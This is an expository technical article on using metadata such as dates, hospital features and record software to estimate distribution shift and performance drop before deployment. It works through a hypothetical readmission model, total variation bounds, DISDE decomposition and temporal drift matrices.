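# Using metadata to estimate how far deployment lies from training data

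## Why the shift to deployment often cannot be measured

A predictive model learns from past cases, and people then apply it to new ones. To estimate how well it will do, developers usually keep some of the past cases out of training and score the model on them. That score is a fair forecast only if the new cases have the same kinds of input in the same proportions, and the same relation between the inputs (X) and the label (Y), the outcome that the model predicts. A difference between the training and deployment distributions of inputs and labels is called a distribution shift. It can lower the model's accuracy, and developers cannot tell from the held-out cases by how much.

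Anyone with enough labelled data from the deployment environment, where the trained model will work, can measure the loss directly. Often no such data exist, because the site has not opened, the year has not arrived or the outcomes take months to appear. People do have metadata, which are facts about an environment or a record that they know without its labels, such as date, place, group or device. An environment is a setting that produces data with its own distribution, such as one hospital in one year. People can compute a single number, called a metadata distance, from the metadata of two environments and use it in place of the unknown distance between their distributions.

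### A readmission model

In a hypothetical example, four hospitals pool their discharge records from 2019 to 2024 and train a model that predicts, on the day a patient is discharged, whether they will return within 30 days. The hospitals plan to install the model at a fifth hospital in 2027. Each hospital in each year counts as one environment, so they have 24 past environments, all labeled. They know the fifth hospital's town, number of beds, rough patient age and insurance mix, and the record software it will run in 2027, but they have no patient records from that year.

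Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, tested a readmission model from an academic hospital at a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who cannot pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's data. Part of the cause was that the two hospitals' data extractions counted emergency visits differently, which metadata such as bed numbers and insurance mix would not have revealed. Once the researchers corrected the count, the change in inputs no longer produced a significant drop in any subgroup.

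### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

The distribution of inputs and labels is the product of P(X) and P(Y|X), and either factor can shift. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. Conditional shift, also called concept drift, is a change in how labels depend on inputs, P(Y|X). It occurs, for example, when a hospital revises a treatment protocol and this changes the outcomes of patients with the same recorded features.

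Sometimes only the meaning of a label changes. When clinicians moved from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, "sepsis" came to cover a different set of patients because the definition was now based on organ failure instead of inflammation. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, which falls within the hypothetical model's training period. Clinicians recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

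Pure cases are rare. Butler and colleagues hold that in health care several components shift together more often than not, and *When Shift Happens* (2025) reports both covariate and conditional shift in its experiments on real tabular benchmarks, which include a hospital readmission dataset. It still pays to keep the two apart in the arithmetic, as Singh and colleagues do. Write Z₀(x) for the model's average loss on patients with inputs x in the training environment, and Z₁(x) for its average loss on such patients in the new one. Then

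E₁[loss] − E₀[loss] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀],

where E₀ and E₁ are averages over the training and the new environment. The bracket is the change that would follow if only the mix of patients had moved. The last term is the change in loss on patients who look the same on paper.

### Total variation distance and the loss bound

Leave the inputs aside for a moment and suppose that three things can happen to a patient in the 30 days after discharge.

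| Outcome | Training | Deployment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Returns to hospital | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| Dies | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. An event can be any set of outcomes. "Returns or dies" has probability 0.20 in training and 0.30 in deployment, and no event has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.10. For a finite list of outcomes, the distance is easier to compute as half the sum of the absolute differences in each outcome's probability, which is the definition that *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) uses. Here that is ½(0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10. The sum is halved because it counts any probability that moves between outcomes twice, once as a decrease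 and once as an increase.

What makes this distance useful is its hold on the loss. Suppose the model's loss is 0.1 for patients who stay at home, 0.6 for those who return and 0.9 for those who die. Its expected loss goes from 0.215 to 0.280, a rise of 0.065, which is less than 0.10. It could not have been more than 0.10. The change in expected loss is the sum, over outcomes, of the loss times the change in probability. Outcomes that gain probability gain 0.10 in total, so with a loss of at most 1 they add at most 0.10. Outcomes that lose probability can only pull the sum down. Swapping the two distributions gives the same limit for a fall. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) states the general result for pairs of inputs and labels: for any function g with values between 0 and 1,

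|E_P[g] − E_Q[g]| ≤ TV(P, Q).

According to a corollary in the same work, if a model is optimal for a stand-in training distribution, its expected loss in deployment exceeds that of the best possible model by at most twice the distance.

The performance drop is the model's score in its training environment minus its score in another environment. If the score is accuracy, the drop is at most the total variation distance between the two environments, but a large distance does not always mean a drop. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, three standard comparison methods flagged a shift in an input that the model did not use and that had no effect on the label. The bound also requires the loss to have a maximum, and squared error has none when the model predicts a quantity with no upper limit, such as cost.

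### What can be measured, and with which data

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu et al., 2026) distinguishes three cases by the data available: labels from the training environment alone, those labels plus unlabelled deployment inputs, and a sample of deployment labels.

The hospitals have no deployment data yet, so they can estimate neither term of the loss change for 2027. They can measure how their 24 past environments differ from one another and check whether metadata would have predicted those differences, but any conclusion they draw from this about the fifth hospital is extrapolation.

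**Unlabelled inputs.** Early in 2027 the fifth hospital will have discharge records whose 30-day windows are still open. This delay is short by the standards of the field. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes labels that arrive after days or weeks in card fraud and after months or years in some clinical settings. The hospitals can use the new records to compare P(X) directly. They can also estimate the patient-mix term if the training records contain patients like the new ones, but they still cannot estimate the term E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

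Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset, with injected drift and simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. A monitor combining unlabelled signals detected covariate shift, alone or mixed with other drift, in every monitoring window, but it never detected conditional shift that left the inputs unchanged. Better engineering would not help, because any statistic that depends only on X keeps the same distribution as long as P(X) does, whatever happens to P(Y|X) (*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, 2026). Monitors that work on unlabelled inputs are therefore reliable only under certain conditions, as *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) acknowledges for its own method.

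An assumption about the type of shift can fill the gap, but the data do not supply that assumption. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for an arbitrary classifier, deployment accuracy is identifiable only when the assumptions, the full training distribution and the deployment inputs together determine a single P(Y|X). The paper illustrates the problem with a pair of bell curves, but a yes/no input also works. Suppose a model has one such input and predicts readmission whenever it is "yes". In training, a quarter of patients are readmitted, and the input is "yes" for 80% of them and for 20% of the rest. The input is therefore "yes" for 35% of all training patients, and the model's error rate is 20%. At the new hospital, the input is "yes" for 50% of patients.

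If P(Y|X) has not changed, the error rate is now about 25%. If the change is instead label shift, in which outcomes change in frequency but the inputs for each outcome keep the same distribution, then half of all patients must be returning and the error rate is still 20%. The records are equally consistent with both explanations. Weighted prediction intervals, which reweight past errors to match the new inputs, depend on the same kind of choice between assumptions.

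Even a stable labelling rule does not help with kinds of patients missing from the training records. If the four hospitals treated only adults and the fifth also admits children, two labelling rules can agree on every past record but disagree on every child. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses this construction to prove that no method learning from the training environment alone can guarantee low error under both rules.

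A few labels make it possible to measure the total change in loss, within sampling error. With 100 labelled discharges and a true error rate of 20%, the standard error of the estimate is 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but not a modest decline. Finer quantities need more labels. Han and colleagues study prediction sets, which list every label that remains plausible for a case. They want the sets to contain the true label at a chosen rate within each class. By their formula, with two classes, a rate of 90% and 95% confidence, the method needs 42 labelled cases of each class before it can rule out any label. If 15% of patients are readmitted, collecting 42 readmissions takes about 280 discharges. After that, halving the error in the estimated threshold takes roughly four times as many labels.

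### Two versions of the fifth hospital

Suppose for simplicity that a patient's recorded inputs fully determine the label, and that the model is wrong on 10% of training cases. Consider two versions of the fifth hospital in 2027, with the same date, patient group and distribution of inputs. In version A, the labels follow the old rule. In version B, patients with certain combinations of inputs, who make up a fifth of cases, get the opposite label, so those who would have counted as readmitted now do not, and vice versa. Local rules about what counts as an admission, together with a new follow-up clinic, could cause a change like this.

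If the model's mistakes are spread evenly, its error rate in A is still 10%. In B it is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%. The total variation distance between A and B is 0.2, because the event "the label breaks the old rule" has probability 0 in A and 0.2 in B.

Every metadata distance from the training environments to A equals the distance to B, because both are computed from identical inputs. Even a million unlabelled records would not distinguish A from B. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar geometric example, in which training and deployment differ only in how the deployment points are labelled. Because A and B can't be told apart, any single-number forecast of the drop will be at least 8 points off in one of them. A safety margin wide enough for B is 16 points wider than necessary if A is true. Han and colleagues prove a similar result for prediction sets. A rule that uses no deployment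 labels and works in both versions of such a pair must return needlessly large sets in one of them.

### The assumption behind every metadata distance

Since neither metadata nor inputs can settle the matter, an assumption has to. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, supply a formal starting point. Let D be the environment, which fixes a distribution of (X, Y) but which nobody observes in full, and let M be the metadata. They assume that (X, Y) is independent of M given D:

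P(X, Y | D, M) = P(X, Y | D).

The metadata M must add nothing to what someone who knew the environment D completely would already know about its data. In one application, D is the person who labels a set of sentences and M is that person's demographic profile. Unlabelled inputs can also serve as M. This condition is mild when M describes the whole environment, and it holds automatically when M is a function of D. It fails when M describes single records. For example, a patient's age helps predict that patient's outcome even for someone who knows the hospital's overall distribution completely, so ages have to enter as a summary, such as the share of patients over 80.

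Under this condition, M gives at most partial information about D. Given M = m, the best available description of the data is an average over all environments compatible with m, including both versions A and B. A randomly assigned serial number would also satisfy the condition, but it would be useless for estimating distance.

A distance needs a further assumption, that environments close in metadata are close in distribution. With ρ for the metadata distance and L for a constant, one way to write it is

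TV(P_d, P_d′) ≤ L · ρ(m_d, m_d′)

for any two environments d and d′. Together with the loss bound, this caps the drop in accuracy at L · ρ. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, make a narrower assumption of this form, about the prediction rules of two environments and not their whole distributions. Their method weights the predictors of past environments by closeness in metadata, and it beat the best earlier method by 10.6% on average across their datasets. That is decent evidence that metadata can rank environments usefully in tasks such as land-use classification. It does not supply a value for L. Yao and colleagues also warn that a ready-made relation such as geographical proximity may not match the relation that matters in a given application, and their method learns part of it from data.

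Versions A and B violate the inequality however large L is, because ρ between them is 0 and the distance is 0.2. One response is to add an allowance ε for differences between environments with the same metadata, which gives TV ≤ L · ρ + ε. Allowing for B then requires an ε of at least 0.2. The other is to collect better metadata. A note that the fifth hospital counts overnight observation as an admission would distinguish B from A before any patient arrived, which unlabelled records could not do, but it would not give the size of the effect.

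If the assumption failed for the four hospitals, some pairs of hospital-years would have nearly the same metadata but very different error rates. A single hospital that counted emergency visits differently from the others could produce such pairs.

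## Choosing what the distance should predict and which metadata can carry it

Before computing a metadata distance, a team has to decide what the distance should predict. It could predict the total variation distance between the full distributions of inputs and labels, the conditional shift alone, or the performance drop of one particular model. A single change can be large by one of these measures and zero by another. A shift in an input that the model ignores can leave its accuracy unchanged, as in the simulation by Singh and colleagues. A conditional shift can also leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose a new policy reverses the outcomes of a group of patients for whom the model was right half the time. The model's right predictions for that group become wrong and its wrong ones become right, so its error rate stays the same even though the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

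What the distance should predict depends on the decision it will inform. The four hospitals have one trained model and want to know how often it will be wrong in 2027, so they should predict its performance drop. A team that has not chosen a model has reason to prefer the distance between full distributions, which bounds the accuracy drop of every model. This matters because two architectures trained on the same records can lose different amounts of accuracy over the same gap in time. The conditional shift is the natural target for someone deciding whether to pay for new labels, because reweighting old records cannot correct for it.

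### Raw data and residuals

A residual is the size of a model's error on one case, |Y − μ̂(X)|, where μ̂(X) is the prediction. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, use the fact that the total variation distance between residuals is never larger than the distance between the raw data. This holds because total variation distance is the largest difference in probability over all events, and any event about the residuals, such as "the error exceeds five days", is also an event about the inputs and labels.

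For a classifier scored by accuracy, the residual is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. The distance between residuals then equals the absolute change in the error rate. Versions A and B of the fifth hospital had a raw-data distance of 0.20. Their error rates were 10% and 26%, so their residual distance is 0.16.

The gap between the two distances can be much wider. Barber and colleagues give an example in which each input depends on the one before it:

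X_i = γX_{i−1} + noise with variance 1 − γ².

Every input in the series has the same normal distribution with variance 1, and neighbouring inputs have correlation γ. The label is a fixed multiple of the input plus independent noise, and the model is a least-squares line fitted to the whole series. Swapping the last point with an earlier one, at position i, puts an almost unrelated value after X_{i−1}. This raises the variance of X_i − γX_{i−1} from 1 − γ² to close to 1 + γ². The raw-data distance between the original and swapped series is therefore at least a constant times γ², however long the series is. With γ = 0.5 and position i far from the end, the distance is at least 0.12.

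The residuals consist almost entirely of label noise, which the swap leaves alone. The distance between them is at most

√8 · κ · p / √(n + 1 − p),

where p is the number of inputs, n is the number of earlier points and κ, the condition number, grows with the correlation between neighbours. For γ = 0.5 and one input, κ is below 9. The limit is then under 0.03 for a million points, and it goes on shrinking as the series grows. This is why Barber and colleagues prefer residuals when they bound how much coverage a prediction interval can lose.

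The drawbacks of a residual distance are that it applies to only one model and requires labels to compute. For a classifier, it can also be zero while errors shift from one group of patients to another, so a hospital that cares which patients the errors affect has to compute it separately for each group.

### Splitting a performance drop with DISDE

Even when the distance is meant to predict the performance drop, knowing what caused past drops helps. Age and insurance mix may track a change in the kinds of patients, but are less likely to track a change in what counts as a readmission.

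The two-part split of the loss change given earlier has a gap here. It averages the training-environment loss Z₀ over the new hospital's patients, and Z₀ is undefined for kinds of patient missing from training. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get around this with a method called DISDE, short for "distribution shift decomposition". They compare the two label relations only on a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs common in both environments. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of patients with inputs x in training and at the new hospital, the share in S is proportional to

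p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

With E_S for an average over S, the change in loss has three parts:

E₁[Z₁] − E₀[Z₀] = (E_S[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E_S[Z₁ − Z₀] + (E₁[Z₁] − E_S[Z₁]).

Here is a made-up case in which age group is the only input.

| Patients | Share in training | Share at new hospital | Share in S | Error in training | Error at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 10% | 15% |
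| Adults 65 and over | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 20% | 25% |
| Children | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | undefined | 39% |

The error rate rises from 15% to 26%. On the shared mix of patients, the training-environment error would be 16%, so 1 point of the rise comes from a greater weight on older adults, who were always harder to predict. The new hospital's error on that same mix is 21%, so another 5 points come from the changed relation between inputs and labels. The last 5 points come from the difference between the shared mix and the hospital's actual patients, mostly because of the children.

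Real records have too many inputs for a table of shares, so DISDE estimates the weights with a classifier:

1. Average the model's loss over labelled records from each environment.
2. Train a second classifier to tell, from the inputs alone, which environment a record came from.
3. Weight each training record by the estimated probability that it came from the new environment, and each new record by the probability that it came from training. (These weights suit equal numbers of records. Cai and colleagues give a correction for unequal numbers.)
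4. Take the weighted average loss in each environment, which estimates E_S[Z₀] and E_S[Z₁], and subtract neighbouring terms.

In the table, training records get a weight of 1/3 for adults under 65 and 1/2 for older adults, which changes the mix from 50:50 to 40:60.

DISDE needs labels from both environments, so the hospitals cannot use it for 2027, but they can use it on pairs of past environments to see which part tends to dominate. For tabular data, the label relation is likely to matter a good deal. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that conditional shifts were the most prevalent. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables and hidden confounders. In image recognition, by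 contrast, people label pictures consistently and most of the shift is in the inputs.

Researchers can sometimes identify a missing variable that explains a drop in accuracy. Cai and colleagues trained a model on 2018 census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Using DISDE, they attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. They then added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, and accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. A state's overall education level can be known without individual records. A metadata distance that included it might have flagged Maryland in advance, while one based on the age mix might not.

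### Putting metadata in place of the inputs

Cai and colleagues point out that other descriptions of a record, including its metadata, can replace X in the decomposition. The model still predicts from its usual inputs, but the second classifier uses only the metadata. The outer terms then give the part of the drop associated with a changed mix of, for example, wards and insurance types. The middle term gives the drop among records with matching metadata. If the middle term is large, a distance based on that mix will miss that part of the drop, regardless of how the fields are weighted.

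This check works only when the two environments have some values of the field in common. Records from 2019 and records from 2024 have no calendar year in common, so the shared distribution for that field is empty. Testing a field that describes a whole environment requires comparing many pairs of environments instead. The method is still used where values overlap, as in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which applies the same shared distribution to consumer panels simulated by language models.

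### Distances between datasets and drops in accuracy

Distances computed from the data themselves have a mixed record of predicting accuracy, so using metadata to imitate them may not be enough. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested several such distances on image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each distance, they fitted a regression that predicted the accuracy drop on artificially corrupted images, then used it to predict accuracy on natural shifts, such as sketches and video frames, for 12 network architectures.

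Assuming no drop in accuracy would have given an average error of 23 percentage points. Predictions based on maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two datasets through averages of many functions of their features, were off by 10 points. Taking the model's average confidence as its accuracy gave an error of 9.2 points. The best predictor, with an error of 5.0 points, was the difference of confidences, which is the model's average confidence on the original data minus its average confidence on the new data.

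A team that checks its distance only on simulated shifts could easily pick the wrong one. The Fréchet distance, which compares the means and spreads of two sets of image features, tied with the difference of confidences on unfamiliar kinds of artificial corruption, at 3.9 points, but did worse than average confidence on natural shifts.

The difference of confidences probably did well because it depends on the model's outputs, as a residual does. But it requires unlabelled deployment inputs, and because it uses no labels, it would be identical in versions A and B of the fifth hospital. It was also off by 39 points on photographs that other researchers had collected because classifiers got them wrong.

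Later results are mixed. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text on the output of language models other than the one they had trained on. All three distances it tried were negatively correlated with the loss of performance, so more distant models were, if anything, easier to detect. For the Wasserstein distance, the rank correlations were −0.37 and −0.32 on two datasets. Neither was significant at the usual 5% level, so this is better evidence against a strong positive correlation than for a negative one. *TRACE* (2026) had more success by combining a data distance with the model's sensitivity to its inputs. Its diagnostics rose steadily with the true degradation on synthetic and image benchmarks. However, it assumes pure covariate shift and studies a model retrained on shifted data and then tested on the original data.

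How much performance drops between two datasets can also depend on which one was used for training. Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, trained networks to outline the heart's left ventricle in ultrasound images and scored the overlap with the true outline from 0 to 1. A network trained on the CAMUS dataset scored 0.935 on CAMUS test images and 0.514 on EchoNet-Dynamic. A network trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.931 on EchoNet-Dynamic test images and 0.789 on CAMUS. The first drop is about three times the second, but a symmetric metadata distance, such as total variation, is the same in both directions and so can't account for the difference. The simplest remedy is to fit separate predictions for each training environment.

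### A proxy that ranks two datasets in the wrong order

*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) constructs a case in which the cause of such a failure is known. The proxy is a score for how much regularity a language model can learn from a dataset, not a distance between environments. It is computed from how well the model predicts held-out sequences. Li asks whether the dataset with the higher score also prepares a model better for a particular task.

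Each artificial sequence had 64 tokens. A long opening stretch formed a repetitive background irrelevant to the task, and the last six tokens carried the signal that determined the label. One dataset had a highly regular background but a useful signal in only 10% of sequences, while the other had a weakly patterned background and a useful signal in 95%. Li trained the same small network on each dataset, froze it, and fitted a simple classifier to its internal features. Li then tested on sequences with the background scrambled and the signal unchanged.

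In all three runs, the proxy scored the dataset with the regular background higher. The other dataset gave accuracy 25 and 47 percentage points higher in two runs and 0.6 points lower in the third. When Li gave both datasets the same signal, the accuracy gap nearly vanished but the proxy gap remained. When Li equalized the background instead, the proxy no longer scored the first dataset higher, so its higher score evidently came from the regular background.

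Three runs on synthetic data cannot show how often this happens in practice, and Li acknowledges that a general proxy can work when the dominant regularities are also the ones the task needs. A metadata distance that adds up differences over twenty equally weighted fields carries the same risk. If fifteen of those fields describe the building and its finances, they will determine which hospital counts as near.

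### Choosing the fields

A metadata field is useful only if its value is known for both environments before deployment. The hospitals know which software the fifth hospital will run in 2027, but they can only forecast its share of patients over 80 that year, with some error. An older value of the same field can be used instead. Barber and colleagues used 2016 demographics to judge how similar counties were when predicting county results in the 2020 US presidential election.

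A metadata field should also be linked to how the data arise. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) treats image acquisition and annotation as separate mechanisms and estimates how performance would change if only one shifted between hospitals. If annotation accounts for most of a performance gap, the distance should include the annotation protocol and can give the scanner model a small weight.

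Past data can't show the effect of a field that never changed. If all four hospitals ran the same record software from 2019 to 2024, their records contain no evidence about the effect of switching software. A field that varies along with something else is almost as unhelpful. Elyasi and colleagues could not separate the effect of the scanner's manufacturer from that of the dataset, partly because every CAMUS image came from a GE machine while most Unity images with a known manufacturer came from Philips machines. The 24 hospital-years have a similar weakness, because a field that is constant within each hospital takes at most four values.

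Finally, the field's values must be reliable and mean the same thing everywhere. Elyasi and colleagues had to leave Siemens machines out of their comparison of manufacturers because individual images lacked reliable labels. For the readmission model, an assessment of candidate fields might look like this.

| Field | Known for 2027 | Link to the data | Variation in past environments | Reliability |
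|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for counting emergency visits | Yes, if someone asks | Changes an input directly | One hospital differs | Often undocumented |
| Record software | Yes | Affects codes and default values | One hospital switched in 2022 | Good |
| Number of beds | Yes | Weak | Four nearly constant values | Good |
| Share of patients over 80 | Forecast only | Changes the patient mix | Differs by hospital and year | Good |

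The counting rule is the hardest of these to obtain but probably the most valuable. Bed numbers are easy to get but may add little beyond identifying the hospital.

### Fields that leave traces in the inputs

Most metadata fields stand in for differences that the model isn't given directly, but some leave traces in the inputs that it can use. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied this in vision encoders, networks that turn images into features for other tasks. Camera settings and JPEG compression leave faint traces in the pixels. Both also correlate with subject matter. In a large web collection, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. A network trained to identify the subject can therefore learn to use traces of the camera settings as clues.

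To test this, the researchers recompressed the ImageNet training images with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned one combination to each class and varied how often images received their class's combination instead of a random one. The network's predictions depended more on compression when this pairing was more frequent. With strong pairing, accuracy fell on the ordinary test images but rose on test images paired the same way as the training images. The network also became better at recognizing resizing and camera make, although the researchers had not paired either with the classes.

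For a field like this, a distance that compares only how common each camera is in two environments can be zero even when performance drops sharply. Two hospitals may own the same scanners in the same proportions, but one may send its sickest patients to the oldest machine. The distance also has to account for which patients go to which machine, which staff can often describe before any labels exist. The field's weight also depends on how the model was trained. When Stojnić and colleagues added blurring, colour changes and greyscale conversion to training on the original images, the network became much less sensitive to these traces, and its accuracy on a test set of sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. A team that retrains its model this way should estimate the weight again.

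## Turning dates into a distance

Almost every record has a date, so the time between training and deployment is usually the first metadata distance that a team can compute. The readmission model is trained on records up to 2024, so its gap to 2027 is three years. With the gap in years as the metadata distance ρ, the earlier inequality, TV ≤ L · ρ, would only cap the drop in accuracy. To forecast the drop itself, the hospitals have to find out how much accuracy fell over past three-year gaps and assume that gaps of equal length lower accuracy by about the same amount whenever they begin.

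### Which date counts

A discharge record has at least three dates: the day the patient went home, the day someone extracted the record from the hospital's database, and the day the 30-day window closed and the label became final. The event date, which is the first of these, is usually the one to use because patients and treatments change with it. But a change in how people collect records can look like a change in the world. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined three large collections of web text used to train language models. In all three, the mix of subjects changed most sharply in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Common Crawl, the organisation that gathers the pages, extended its coverage that year.

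The labelling date matters when definitions change. If staff relabel old records under the Sepsis-3 criteria, the records pair old inputs with labels based on a newer definition. The safest approach is to keep the event, collection and labelling dates, measure the gap between event dates in training and deployment, and record changes in collection or labelling as separate yes-or-no fields.

Some models learn in two stages, with data from different periods. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, an early language model, to identify a politician's party, Republican or Democratic, from a tweet. Their measure, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. After training on labelled tweets from 2015, the model scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020. Extra training on unlabelled text from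 2020 raised this to only 50.8, whereas training on labelled tweets from 2020 gave 78.0. For a model like this, the gap between training and deployment should start from the date of the labelled data.

### The temporal drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, describe a procedure for measuring what past gaps have cost:

1. Cut the timeline into K periods, each with enough labelled records to score a model.
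2. Set aside part of each period for testing. Holzinger and Colletti set aside 30%.
3. For each period i, train a model on the remaining records from all periods up to and including i.
4. Score every model on every period. For periods the model trained on, use only the records set aside. For later periods, use all of them.

The scores form a temporal drift matrix M, in which M_ij is the score on period j of the model trained through period i. Three numbers summarise it:

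- In-distribution score = average of M_ii
- Future score = average of M_ij over all j > i
- Decay = in-distribution score − future score

For an error measure, where lower is better, the order of subtraction is reversed. Holzinger and Colletti also average all cells with the same gap ℓ = j − i to see how the loss depends on the gap. They call the result a forgetting curve.

Suppose that the four hospitals did this for 2021 to 2024 and got these invented accuracies, in percent.

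| Trained through | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 84 | 82 | 76 | 75 |
| 2022 | 84 | 84 | 78 | 80 |
| 2023 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 83 |
| 2024 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 84 |

The diagonal averages 83 and the six future cells to its right average 79, so the decay is 4 points. The forgetting curve starts at 83 and falls to 81 after one year, 78 after two and 75 after three. That is a drop of 8 points over three years, but only one cell has a three-year gap. With all six years from 2019 to 2024, the hospitals would have three cells with a three-year gap and one with a five-year gap.

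The data should also come from the same hospitals in every year. If one hospital had joined in 2022, some of the apparent effect of time would come from adding that hospital.

The averages combine two causes of loss, a harder test year and an out-of-date model. The model trained through 2022 fell from 84% to 78% on 2023. The model trained through 2023 scored only 80% on that year, so 4 of the 6 points came from 2023 being harder and 2 from the older model being out of date. The model trained through 2023 did 3 points better on 2024 than on 2023, but it was still 1 point behind the model trained through 2024.

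### The temporal degradation slope

Comparing models on the same test year removes differences in difficulty between years. Luu and colleagues summarise such comparisons in one number. Write S(s→t) for the score on period t of a model trained on period s, and let

D(s→t) = −(S(s→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(s − t).

The sign makes losses negative for models older than the test period and positive for newer ones, so losses that grow steadily in both directions form a single rising line. The temporal degradation for test period t is the slope of the best-fitting line of D against s, and the final figure is the average of these slopes over test periods.

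For 2024 in the invented matrix, the values of D are −9, −4, −1 and 0, and the slope is 3 points per year. A real calculation would use different models, each trained on a single period with the same amount of data, as Luu and colleagues do. If each model is instead trained on all earlier records, the newer models also have more data, which makes the older ones look more outdated than they are.

Luu and colleagues ran more than 500 experiments on eight tasks. These are their results for six of them, where r measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strong the linear relation is between the gap and the loss.

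| Task | Points lost per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Politician's party from a tweet | 7.72 | 0.98 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 | 0.85 |
| Summary of a news article | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Framing of a news article | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Type of name mentioned in a tweet | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The highest slope is about 30 times the lowest, and the two Twitter tasks differ by a factor of eight, so knowing the text's source is not enough to choose a slope. The slope for party is high partly because Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. For Yelp ratings, the gap in years accounts for only about 9% of the variation in loss (r = 0.30).

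The gap in years did at least as well as a simple measurement of the text. Luu and colleagues computed how many of the 10,000 most common words two periods shared. In all eight tasks, this overlap correlated less strongly with performance than the gap in years did with the loss in performance. The two correlations do not measure quite the same thing, but the result is encouraging because dates are metadata that can be used without analyzing the text.

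### How much the cost of a gap varies

Holzinger and Colletti compared types of model on three datasets. Yearbook has 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, and the task is to predict each student's recorded sex. The second dataset has Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the task is to predict their star ratings. The third has scientific papers posted on arXiv from 2000 to 2025, and the task is to sort them into seven subjects.

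On Yearbook, a large convolutional network, which builds its features from small regions of the image, averaged about 93% accuracy on the last year of its training data and 79% on later years, a loss of 13.7 points. A small multilayer perceptron, whose design does not encode which pixels are neighbours, lost only 7.1 points, from about 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti's explanation is that the details that best separate the classes in one period, such as hairstyles, are also the first to go out of date.

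Part of the difference, though, arises because the perceptron started closer to the 50% accuracy of guessing, so it had only about 19 points to lose. It lost 37% of that advantage, compared with 32% for the convolutional network. The convolutional network also remained more accurate on later years, so low decay alone is not a reason to prefer a model.

The arXiv results are measured in AUC, the chance that a model scores a paper on a subject higher for that subject than a paper not on it. Every type of network that Holzinger and Colletti trained lost between 2.7 and 3.4 points. Two of the pretrained language models that they kept frozen, training only a simple classifier on top, lost 6.5 and 7.3 points.

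The decay score for Yearbook's portraits is four or five times the score for arXiv's papers, but it also averages over longer gaps, so it doesn't show that portraits drift that much faster. In a full matrix with K periods, the average gap in the future cells is (K + 1)/3 periods, which is 35 years for Yearbook and 9 for arXiv. The two datasets have similar losses per year of gap, although accuracy and AUC are different scales.

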